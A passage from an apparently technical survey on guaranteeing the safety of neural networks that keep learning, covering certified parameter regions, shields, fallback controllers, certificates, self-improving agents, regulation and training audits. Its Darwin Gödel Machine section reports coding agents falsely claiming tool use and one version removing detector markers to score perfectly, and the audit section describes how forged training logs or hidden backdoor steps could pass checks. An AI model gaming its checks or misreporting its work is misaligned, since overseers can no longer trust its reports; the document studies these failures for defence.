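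Here the requirement was on macro accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that the rarer class counts equally. The certificates guaranteed a useful minimum on Jigsaw for every combination of embedding model and new data set. Staying inside the box sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data. In some cases the result matched or exceeded EWC with M2-BERT, one of the five embedding models. But comparing another embedding model with M2-BERT doesn't isolate the effect of the box, because the other model may produce better embeddings.

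A similar test started with a classifier that labeled English reviews as positive, neutral or negative, then updated it on other languages. The certificates were again informative, and with some embedding models the accuracy was close to that of EWC with Voyage-3.

In both tests, the proof covers changes to one linear layer. Replacing or retraining the embedding model would void the proof, as with the encoder in safeNLP.

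### How strong the guarantee is

The definition averages over every example the old task could produce, but a developer has only a finite sample. With N independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with confidence 1 − β, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most

√(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

For 10,000 examples and 99 percent confidence, this margin is about 1.5 percentage points. The buffered method draws 200 examples per task when it computes a new box, so its margin at the same confidence is 10.7 points. A measured minimum of 90 percent then guarantees only about 79 percent.

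One sample can cover every update in the box because the certificate assumes the worst network in the box for each example. But the box must not depend on that sample. If the developer certifies several boxes on the same examples, the margin has to grow. In the photograph experiments, a 200-iteration search saved a box after every second iteration, which gives about 100 boxes. With 10,000 examples, covering all these boxes raises the margin from 1.5 to 2.1 points.

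Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling state that the examples must be held out from training. Yet their published algorithm uses the same data set for both training and the search for the box, and they don't specify a separate sample for the final certificate. If the certificate uses the same data, Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply, and the experiments don't support the stated level of confidence. The search may have enlarged the box in directions that are harmless for those examples but harmful for new ones. The effect may be small for simple digits, and is easy to avoid by reserving some examples for the certificate alone.

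The guarantee also assumes that the old task's data distribution stays the same, but developers often update a network because its inputs have changed.

Even on the old distribution, the guarantee is only an average, like the one from conformal prediction. An update could therefore make the network much worse on night scenes if it offset this on daytime ones. A separate limit for each condition would prevent this, but each would need its own sample and would probably shrink the box.

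### Guarantees built into the architecture

Sometimes a designer can choose a form of network that meets the requirement for every parameter value. For the small network, it is enough to cap the output:

F(x) = min(1.5, f(x)).

F can't exceed 1.5 whatever a and b are, so the proof still holds after any amount of training. But the cap can interfere with learning. If training on a target of 3 takes a from 1 to 1.8, the output at x = 1 is 1.5 and the gradient is zero, because the cap is flat there. If the target later changes to 1, the gradient is still zero and training can't lower a. A smooth cap such as 1.5·(1 − e^(−f(x))) has no completely flat part, although learning is slow where the curve is nearly flat.

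A designer can also build in some relations between inputs and outputs. For example, the database network from the NN4Sys benchmark should never give a smaller estimate for a larger input. The designer can ensure this by writing every weight as eᵛ and training v. The weights are then always positive, and a ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the network's output never decreases as its input grows.

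This restricts what the network can represent. If it has one input and uses only ReLUs and positive weights, its slope never decreases as the input grows, so it can't learn a curve that rises and then levels off. Adding units that compute min(0, z) removes this restriction while keeping the guarantee. For example, 1 + min(0, x − 1) rises until x = 1 and then stays flat.

An architecture can also make it quick to verify a network again after further training. Designs such as SortNet aim for an image classifier in which no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value. If a classifier has this property and the correct class leads by more than 2ε, changing every pixel by up to ε can't alter the answer, because the leading score falls by at most ε and the others rise by at most ε. Training can still change the size of the lead, so the developer has to measure certified accuracy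 again after an update, but this takes only one ordinary run per image.

A designer can build in a requirement only if it can be expressed as a formula that the network can compute. A limit on the output can be expressed this way, but nobody can define a rule about pedestrians in terms of pixels. Accuracy on an old task also can't be built in, because a network that can learn either answer to a question has some parameter values that give the wrong one. Preserving accuracy therefore still requires a certified region or a new check after each update.

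## Can a system be kept safe and still learn and act?

A certified region or a built-in cap ensures that an update won't break a requirement, but not that the network will learn anything. The same problem arises with machines that act, since a drone can satisfy a requirement not to hit buildings by staying on the ground.

### The do-nothing solution

Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling point out that a mechanism that never changes an acceptable network meets their definition of a safe update. The definition doesn't require good performance on the new task, because the new data could come from an attacker and contradict the old task.

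A liveness property (something good must eventually happen) rules out doing nothing, but it may be impossible to satisfy together with the safety property. Suppose a program moves the small network's a back to 1.5 whenever a training step takes it higher. On the example x = 1 with target 3, the loss can then never fall below ½(1.5 − 3)² = 1.125, so a goal such as "the loss eventually falls below 1" cannot be met.

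Such conflicts have different causes:

- **Contradictory requirements.** No network can output 3 at x = 1 and also stay at or below 1.5.
- **A network that is too simple.** To output 1 at x = 0.5, the small network needs a = 2, and its output at x = 1 is then 2. A network with a different pair of ReLUs, 2·max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − ½), outputs 1 at both inputs.
- **A proof that is too coarse.** To output 1 at x = 1, the small network needs only a = 1, which is safe, but the certified box from the previous section stopped a at 0.75.

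A larger network or a tighter proof can remove a conflict between requirements that could all be met. If the requirements contradict each other, someone has to give one of them up.

A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. If the drone has not arrived after 30 minutes, it has violated its specification, so staying on the ground no longer satisfies it. The designer then has to choose a deadline that the drone can meet safely in every case the model allows.

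### How a shield works

Much of the research on this conflict concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards. From these rewards it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that earn more. The agent has to try actions to learn what they do, so it will probably try unsafe ones. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces actions that could violate a safety property.

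Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrate the method with a 100-litre hot water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres. The agent opens and closes the valve, and tries to learn which water levels save heating energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Building the shield takes four steps:

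1. **Safety automaton.** Software translates the specification into a small machine with a finite number of states. Its state records the valve's setting and how recently it changed. Breaking a rule leads to an error state.
2. **Abstract model.** The designer describes how the water level can change under each setting. The model needs only the possible changes, not their probabilities, and it leaves out the heater, which doesn't affect safety.
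3. **Winning region.** The software combines the automaton and the model into a game, which has 602 states for the tank. The agent chooses the valve setting and an imaginary opponent chooses the flows. The software marks the error states as dangerous, then adds every state from which the opponent can force the game into a dangerous state whatever the agent does. It repeats this until there is nothing to add. The remaining states form the winning region.
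4. **Permitted actions.** In each state, the shield permits every action that keeps the game in the winning region whatever the opponent does.

The calculation makes the shield act well before an accident. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres. The model treats levels above 99 litres as unsafe, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. Once the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again. Levels below 1 litre are unsafe, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

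A shield keeps the state in the winning region whatever policy the agent follows, even a random one or one that changes after every step. The proof of this invariant doesn't depend on the agent's parameters, so further training can't break it. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or check the action the agent chooses and replace it if necessary.

The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the abstract model allows. If the valve could let in 3 litres per second, the tank might overflow even though the proof is correct.

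### What shields achieved in experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the water tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game *Seaquest*. Each shield for the tank, the grid worlds and the car took at most about two seconds to compute. The car had to drive around a block without hitting a wall. Without a shield, it still crashed at the end of training, while with one it never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, the shield forced a submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, and the agent's score stayed about the same. In the tank, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

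A shield can speed up learning because the agent doesn't waste time on disastrous actions. The way the shield corrects the agent also affects what the agent learns. In one grid world, the only shielded version that found the best path ranked three actions, let the shield pick the first safe one and received no penalty for unsafe suggestions. The other shielded versions were safe but settled for a worse path.

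Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues later applied shields to more games. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best available agents violated most of them. Their shield needs no separate abstract model, because it uses the game's emulator to explore a limited number of future steps. It made the agents safer overall, but it can miss an action that makes a disaster unavoidable if the disaster happens after the last step explored.

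### When safety blocks the goal

The imaginary opponent treats unlikely events the same as likely ones. In Könighofer and colleagues' example, a drone flies over a grid of buildings, and wind may push it one cell off course. The shield blocks any action after which a series of unlucky gusts could force a collision. If every route to the target passes through cells where this could happen, the drone can never arrive, even if it would almost always arrive safely without the shield. If the drone starts in such a cell, no shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement.

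One way to lower it is to tolerate a small probability of failure, but a separate limit on each action isn't enough. Suppose the total risk may not exceed 10 percent, and the agent has four chances to take an action that fails 10 percent of the time. A shield that ignores past risks can permit the action all four times, because each check assumes that the agent will act safely from then on. The total risk is then about 34 percent.

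Remembering past risks doesn't fully solve the problem. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any tolerance strictly between 0 and 100 percent, there is an environment in which no shield can both keep every policy within that tolerance and leave every safe policy unchanged.

For example, a robot enters a left or a right corridor with equal probability. Each corridor has a shortcut with a 2 percent risk of a crash, and the total risk may not exceed 1 percent. A policy that takes only one of the two shortcuts is safe because its total risk is 1 percent. A policy that takes whichever shortcut is available has a risk of 2 percent. When the robot is about to take the left shortcut, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the right corridor. If the shield permits both shortcuts, it permits an unsafe policy.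 If it blocks one, it interferes with a safe policy. If no risk is allowed, the conflict disappears because both shortcuts are forbidden.

Heck and colleagues therefore propose shields that satisfy weaker conditions:

- An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have been as careful as possible in the other corridor. It permits both shortcuts here, so it doesn't guarantee the limit.
- A *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have taken the greatest possible risk there. It guarantees the limit, but in experiments it permitted no more than a shield with zero tolerance.
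- A *saturated* shield permits as much as it can without breaking the guarantee. It might permit the left shortcut and always block the right one.

They also build permissive shields gradually, starting with one that permits only the safest actions. After each run, a program checks the choices that the shield blocked and permits them in future runs if the total risk stays within the limit. The order matters, because permitting a useless shortcut early can leave too little of the risk limit for a useful one. The program must also wait until a run ends to update the shield. If it updated the shield during a run, it would permit the left shortcut in runs through the left corridor and the right shortcut in runs through the right one, which would again give a risk of 2 percent.

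### A shield needs a model

Reinforcement learning is most useful when nobody knows exactly how the environment behaves, but building a shield requires that knowledge before learning begins. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their method. They consider it unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the environment's state.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns part of the model along with the policy. The program is given the states that can follow each action, but not their probabilities. It estimates a range for each probability from the agent's experience and regularly computes a new shield. If an action's estimated risk is between 10 and 30 percent and the limit is 20 percent, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one permits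 it.

A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the evidence needed to relax it. For example, a shield might allow only actions with a failure risk of at most 5 percent. Even if an action is perfectly safe, it takes 90 trials without a failure to show with 99 percent confidence that its risk is within that limit, and the agent can't run those trials if the shield blocks the action until then.

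Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield when exploring. At each step, the agent has a 5 percent chance of choosing at random from all actions, including those the shield would block. In a run of 20 steps, the probability of at least one random choice is 64 percent, so the shield cannot guarantee safety during training. When they restricted the random choices to permitted actions, the agent tended to stop exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five test environments it missed better ones.

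The "gravity" environment shows most clearly how safety and achievement can conflict. The agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in, and it receives a small penalty for each step. The table gives results for the final policies.

| Shield | Average reward | Probability of an unsafe run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
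| Learned, updated every 2,000 runs | 12.92 | 8.2% |
| Learned, updated every 1,000 runs | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Learned, updated every 250 runs | −2.32 | 0.0% |

The safest agent's total reward was negative because the penalties for its steps exceeded its rewards for reaching checkpoints. The agent with the most reward almost always crashed. A shield based on the true probabilities allowed much more reward than a learned shield with similar risk, which suggests that much of the lost reward came from uncertainty about the model, not from safety itself. No update interval was best in all the environments.

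Caution didn't always improve safety either. In a simulation of aircraft collision avoidance, the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often. The risk estimates for that route became precise, while those for unexplored routes stayed uncertain. The cautious shield therefore kept the agent on the familiar route, even though a safer one may have existed.

Another approach, called safe policy improvement, accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one (Delgrange, 2026, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*). The program keeps every model consistent with the data and compares the two policies in each. Suppose there are two such models, and the old policy earns 10 in both, while the new one earns 14 in one and 9 in the other. The program rejects the new policy because it might be worse.

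This guarantee only covers performance compared with the old policy, so it helps with safety only if the old policy is safe and the measure of performance includes safety. Keeping the old policy always satisfies the guarantee. If the data come only from that policy, they may never show whether an action it avoids would be better. Delgrange adds that existing methods need large amounts of data and don't scale to general environments.

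### A verified fallback

Engineers can also let an unverified controller run the machine and keep a verified one ready to take over. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s, partly to let engineers upgrade control software on a running system. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch between them.

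The switch has to hand control to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose a cart moves at most 1 metre between checks, and the simple controller needs 3 metres to stop it. The switch must act if the cart is less than 4 metres from a wall, because by the next check it could have less than 3 metres left. The complex controller can be a network that keeps learning, because the proof uses only the cart's top speed and the behaviour of the simple controller.

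This requires less knowledge than predicting everything the learned controller might do, but the engineers still need a correct limit on the cart's speed and a reliable stopping distance. A Simplex switch can also be more restrictive than a shield, because it permits only states from which one particular controller can recover, whereas a shield permits any action that leaves some safe strategy available.

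For a cart, the simple fallback controller may just stop the cart, which is the do-nothing solution again. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback controller has to keep it flying. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller is based on the older, well-tested control laws of the Boeing 747.

Even a fallback that keeps the machine moving doesn't guarantee progress. The learned controller may steer towards a wall and the fallback may steer away. If they repeat this forever, the machine will never reach its goal, even though it never crashes.

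### Certifying progress as well as safety

A mathematical certificate can rule out such endless loops. For safety, engineers look for a barrier certificate, a function B of the machine's state x that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B is still at most 0 after the next step.

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 form an invariant region that contains no unsafe state. To prove progress, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which is never negative and falls with every step until the machine reaches its goal. If V falls by at least c > 0 each step, the machine must reach the goal within V(x₀)/c steps, where x₀ is the starting state. V plays the same role here as the count of remaining halvings in the remainder program.

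Suppose an object's position x grows by 20 percent per step, and a controller pushes it back by kx:

next x = 1.2x − kx.

The object starts between −1 and 1 and must stay there, and the goal is to bring it within 0.1 of zero. When k = 0.2, the push exactly cancels the growth, so the object stays where it is and B(x) = |x| − 1 works as a barrier certificate. The controller is safe, but it reaches the goal only if the object starts there. When k = 0.7, each step halves x. The same barrier works, and V(x) = |x| falls by at least 0.05 per step outside the goal. V has to fall by at most 0.9, so the object arrives within 18 steps. Starting from 1, it actually takes four.

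The controller can also keep learning. For any k between 0.25 and 2.15, each step reduces |x| by at least 5 percent, which amounts to at least 0.005 while the object is outside the goal. If the program keeps k in this range, training can change k after every step and the object will still arrive within 180 steps. The range is like a locally invariant domain, a region of parameters that all meet the specification, except that here the specification also requires progress toward the goal. This guarantees that the system will stay safe and reach the goal while it keeps learning, although the goal was fixed in advance and the proof relies on the exact growth rate.

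### Why the search for a certificate may never end

For more complicated machines, researchers often train a second neural network as the certificate. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) popularised a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains the controller and the certificate on a sample of states. The verifier then searches all allowed states for one where a condition fails. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the sample and trains again. If it shows that none exists, the proof is complete.

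If the loop ends with a proof, the result is as reliable as the verifier and the model of the machine. But the loop may never end, even on a simple problem. Suppose the learner makes the small network's a as large as possible, and checks the limit ax ≤ 1.5 only at the counterexamples it has received. It starts with a = 3, which violates the limit for every x above 0.5. Each time, the verifier returns the midpoint of the violating range as the counterexample.

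| Round | a | Violating inputs | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | above 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | above 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1.714 | above 0.875 | 0.9375 |
| 4 | 1.6 | above 0.9375 | 0.96875 |

The value of a approaches 1.5 but never reaches it. If the learner instead keeps the output at or below 1.4 at every counterexample, a falls to 1.87, then 1.55, then 1.42, and the proof succeeds after three counterexamples. If the verifier always returned the worst input, x = 1, one counterexample would be enough.

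A safety margin doesn't help if the chosen network can't represent any valid certificate, or if none exists. The learner may also get stuck on a poor solution, and the verifier may run out of time. If the loop between learner and verifier is still running, that doesn't show which of these is happening.

The control tasks in the verification competition's cersyve benchmark come from *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024), a paper by Yujie Yang and colleagues on this kind of search. A network assigns a value to each state, and the states with a value of at most zero form the safe region that the verifier checks.

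A network that gives every state a positive value defines an empty region. This region passes verification because it contains no unsafe state and no step can leave it, but the network is useless as a certificate. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues added a training loss term that enlarges the region. They trained each network first on ordinary data, then on counterexamples from a fast search, and finally on counterexamples from a verifier, and obtained verified regions for all nine tasks. These certificates show that a controller can stay safe, but not that it will reach a goal.

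Both kinds of certificate need a model of the machine. Delgrange objects that many such methods require fully known and differentiable dynamics, and that these assumptions fail in open-ended settings. For example, a warehouse robot that learns a model from the main corridor may predict that a rarely used shortcut is safe, because it has never encountered the forklifts there.

### Self-modification that requires a proof

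Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the idea of proving progress to a program that can rewrite all of its own code. His Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, starts with one program that solves problems and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms about its hardware, its environment, its own code and its utility, a number that measures how well it does over its lifetime.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite its own code, including its proof searcher, but only after finding a proof that switching to the new code now gives a higher expected utility than continuing to search. Because this comparison includes the alternatives that the search might find later, Schmidhuber could prove that each switch is optimal in this sense, provided the axioms are consistent and correct.

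A Gödel machine that never finds a suitable proof satisfies its rule but keeps running its original code and never improves. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof in the machine's system, so it may have to miss some real improvements. Other useful proofs may exist but take too long to find.

Successors that rely on proofs raise a further difficulty, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed in 2013. To approve such a successor in general, the machine would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. It can't do this if the successor uses the same formal system, because a consistent system strong enough for this kind of reasoning can't prove its own reliability. The machine may therefore be able to approve only successors that use a weaker system, or changes whose effects it can check individually.

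The axioms create the same circularity that affects shields. To prove that a change will help a programming assistant, for example, the machine would need axioms about the tasks that people will give it. The guarantee also concerns utility, so the machine would stay within a safety limit only if its utility function or axioms required it to.

### Replacing proof with testing

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops the proof requirement. They argue that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. The machine is a coding agent, a language model with a program that gives it tools and instructions. The agent proposes changes to this program, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks. The language model stays frozen.

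Any new version that runs and can still edit code joins an archive, and later rounds can start from any version in it. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents. A Gödel machine would have accepted those changes only if it could prove in advance that they would eventually help.

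Testing made progress possible because it needs no theory of why a change works, but it gives much weaker evidence than a proof does. On 200 tasks, a score of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Test scores also can't establish limits on what an agent might do on a task outside the test.

An agent can also improve its score without doing what the test was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some agents falsely reported running software tools. They gave the system the goal of reducing these false reports, which they detected using markers in the agent's log. One version achieved a perfect score by removing the markers. Requiring a proof of improvement would not necessarily have prevented this, because a Gödel machine whose utility was the detector's score could have proved that removing the markers was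 an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits. These limits acted as a shield because they applied to every version of the agent, however it had changed, but nobody had proved that an agent couldn't get around them.

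## What can an auditor check about a model that was trained or is still learning?

Several of the guarantees described so far depend on facts that only the developer can observe. Differential privacy, for example, holds only if the developer clipped the gradients and added the noise. An auditor is someone outside the development team, such as a regulator or a customer, who has to decide whether to believe the developer's claims. This is harder when a network keeps learning in use, because the public may be using a different version from the one the auditor approved.

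### What regulators ask for

In the United States, a manufacturer that changes an approved medical device may have to apply for approval again. Software that improves with new data could therefore require repeated applications. To avoid this, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a predetermined change control plan as part of the first application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again, although Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new application.

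Under the guidance, manufacturers should state whether people or the software will install each change, so a plan can cover a device that keeps learning in use. Much of the evidence for such a device is a test the manufacturer promises to run before each update. Suppose an unacceptable version has a 5 percent chance of passing that test. If the manufacturer tries 24 such versions, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 percent. A good plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter with each one.

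The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered these changes.

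Nobody can list in advance the weights that future data will produce, so a provider would presumably have to set limits instead, such as the training method, the kind of data and the lowest acceptable accuracy. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider has to examine those limits before the system goes on sale.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (EUR-Lex) also changes the definition of a safety component, because the old one risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. Whether a component has a safety function now depends on the purpose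 its provider intends.

Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act requires a formal proof that a planned change is harmless. A certified region of parameter values could provide such a proof. Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling argue that without a guarantee in advance, each update to a safety-critical model requires a complete re-evaluation, which may be impossible if the original data are no longer accessible.

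### Aviation requires a frozen model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter. Its concept paper of March 2024 (Issue 02) covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval. At first, the agency will also refuse supervised learning in aircraft components at the two highest levels of criticality.

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned work of showing that a developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The developer has to provide several kinds of evidence:

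- The test data cover the whole declared range of operating conditions.
- Converting the trained model into the version that runs on the aircraft hasn't damaged its required properties. EASA expects that developers will need specific methods for this, such as formal verification.
- Any differences between the training computers and the target computers, including their mathematical libraries, have acceptable effects. The developer can skip this analysis by verifying all the model's properties on the target computer.
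- The data sets and the tools that processed them are under version control.

A formal proposal followed in November 2025. EASA says it responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aviation through the sector's own rules. In Halldale's article about the proposal, *Navigating the Runway*, EASA confirms that certified systems may not learn during operation. Developers must retrain them offline and introduce each update through a controlled, documented process.

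In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). The addition doesn't by itself permit learning in flight, because a developer can train an agent in a simulator and then freeze it.

The 2024 concept paper lists reproducibility among its record-keeping principles. The list does not explain the term, so it could mean that a repeated training run must produce exactly the same weights or just a model that performs equally well. Reproducing the exact weights is much harder.

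### Why two runs give two models

A training program uses random numbers to choose the starting weights and the order of the examples. A developer can repeat those choices by recording and reusing the seed, the number from which the program generates all the others. Two runs with the same seed may still differ, because parallel processors can add numbers in different orders and so round the sums differently.

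Training can amplify such tiny differences. Suppose a network computes w²x and is trained on x = 1 with target 1, loss ½(w² − 1)² and step size 0.05. When w is close to zero, each step multiplies it by about 1.1. If rounding leaves w at 10⁻⁸ on one machine and at −10⁻⁸ on another, the two values are more than 1 apart within 200 steps, and the runs converge to w = 1 and w = −1.

Both runs learned the same function, since w² is 1 in both. An auditor who compared only the weights would see a large difference between two networks that behave identically. In larger networks, repeated runs usually also produce networks that give different outputs on some inputs.

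Bitwise reproducibility means that repeated runs give results that match in every bit. It requires a fixed order for every sum, which rules out some of the fastest algorithms. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a deterministic mode, but according to its documentation, deterministic operations are often slower. The mode also doesn't guarantee identical results across PyTorch versions or types of hardware.

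In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. They had switched off the random choice of words but still got 80 different texts. The main cause was that the server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which numbers are added. After they rewrote the operations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten operations took 42 seconds instead of 26. They would also slow down reinforcement learning for language models, because the model has to generate text throughout the training run.

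### Replaying part of a run

An auditor can accept results that are close enough instead of requiring identical bits. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed this, partly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. A thief might have a copy of the final weights but wouldn't have the history of the run.

The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings and a list of the examples in each batch. The auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and measures how far the result is from the saved weights. To save time, the auditor replays only the intervals with the largest weight changes, assuming that a forged record would have to contain a large change somewhere. The experiments used image classifiers as large as ResNet-50, which has about 23 million parameters.

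An auditor who instead replays randomly chosen intervals would probably catch widespread cheating but miss a single false interval. If 100 out of 1,000 intervals are false, replaying 20 at random has about an 88 percent chance of including at least one false interval. If only one is false, the chance is 2 percent, and one interval may be enough to insert a backdoor.

Even a complete replay can miss a gradual change, because the tolerance applies to each interval separately. The small network from earlier, f(x) = a·max(0, x) + b·max(0, −x), starts from a = b = 1 and is trained only on x = 1. Training on that input never changes b, but suppose the trainer secretly adds 0.01 to b after every step and saves the result, and the auditor accepts any difference up to 0.01. Each replay starts from the saved value of b and ends within 0.01 of the next saved value, so every step passes. After 51 steps,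 b is 1.51 and the network exceeds its limit of 1.5 at x = −1.

Other researchers later found that a forger could produce a log that passes the Proof-of-Learning check without having done the training it describes.

An auditor also needs to check whether the trainer used the data listed in the log. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the fact that a network fits examples unusually well for a short time after training on them. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on examples that the log lists as recent, the trainer probably didn't use them. The trainer also has to commit to a random seed in a way the auditor can verify, so it can't search for one that puts the examples in a convenient order. Data left out of the log is harder to detect, because the auditor doesn't know which examples to test.

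### Replaying a run exactly

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the tolerance. The trainer and the auditor both compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round the intermediate results to 32 bits. Two processors may produce 64-bit results that differ in the last digits, but rounding usually removes the difference.

Rounding fails to make the trainer's and auditor's results match when a number is almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. For example, 0.3400001 and 0.3399999 both round to 0.3 at one decimal place, but 0.3500001 rounds to 0.4 and 0.3499999 to 0.3. The trainer therefore records whether each borderline number was rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds it the same way. The auditor should follow this record only if their own result is also close to the halfway point, because otherwise a dishonest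 trainer could use the record to steer the calculation.

When training is exactly reproducible, the two sides can compare short digital fingerprints of the weights instead of the full sets, because changing even one bit of the weights gives a different fingerprint. If the final fingerprints differ, they compare those from halfway through the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. In a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons identify the first disputed step, and a referee has to repeat only that step.

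Srivastava and colleagues replicated training exactly across three types of Nvidia graphics processor. They tested full training and fine-tuning, on ResNet-50 and on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. An auditor has to repeat the entire run to find out whether there is anything to dispute, which takes a lot of computation. Training in 64-bit arithmetic is also slower, because the three processors' peak 64-bit speed is at most 1/32 of their 32-bit speed, though the slowdown in a real run depends on how much of the time goes into arithmetic.

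### Proving a run without revealing it

To replay a run, the auditor has to see the training data and the weights, which a company may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof of training lets the auditor check the run without seeing either. The trainer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the data and the weights, which hides them but prevents the trainer from changing them later. The trainer then proves that the committed weights result from running the stated training procedure on the committed data.

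Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The usual way of computing the product takes a billion multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that a checker can instead pick a random list r of zeros and ones and test whether

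C·r = A·(B·r).

This takes about three million multiplications. If C is wrong, the test detects the error at least half the time, so 20 repetitions reduce the chance of missing it to less than one in a million. Proof systems for training apply related random checks to all the operations in a gradient step, and the commitments let the auditor run these checks without seeing the matrices. The systems use whole numbers of limited size, so the order of addition doesn't matter, but the trainer must also use that arithmetic during training.

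*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Kaizen. The researchers tested it on a 10-million-parameter version of VGG-11, an image classifier. The proof was 1.63 megabytes, and the auditor could check it in 130 milliseconds however long the training run was. But the trainer needed 15 minutes to produce the proof for each step, with only 16 images per batch. At that rate, one pass through 50,000 images would take more than a month.

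A differently designed system can produce the proof much faster. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports less than a second per update for an eight-layer network that also has 10 million parameters, with 64 examples per batch. The comparison with Kaizen isn't like-for-like, because the networks differ and Kaizen also combines the proofs for all the steps into one short proof.

### A faithful record of an unsafe model

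These methods audit the training procedure, so they can show that a particular run produced a particular model, but not that the model is safe. In the small network, for example, a gradient step raised a to 1.8 and broke the network's limit. An exact replay would still confirm that step, and a zero-knowledge proof of it would be valid.

A training record can be true and still omit something important. The developer may have trained 50 models and submitted the record of the only one that passed a test. An attacker may also have planted examples in the data before the run began, and every later step would still be correct.

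An audit of behaviour examines what the finished model does, so it doesn't require a record of the training. A verifier needs the model's weights, while a tester only needs to be able to run it. If a model makes no serious error on 3,000 randomly chosen tasks, then with 95 percent confidence its rate of serious errors on tasks of that kind is below 0.1 percent. If the model then learns further, this result applies only to the version tested, and making the same claim about the new version would take another 3,000 tasks.

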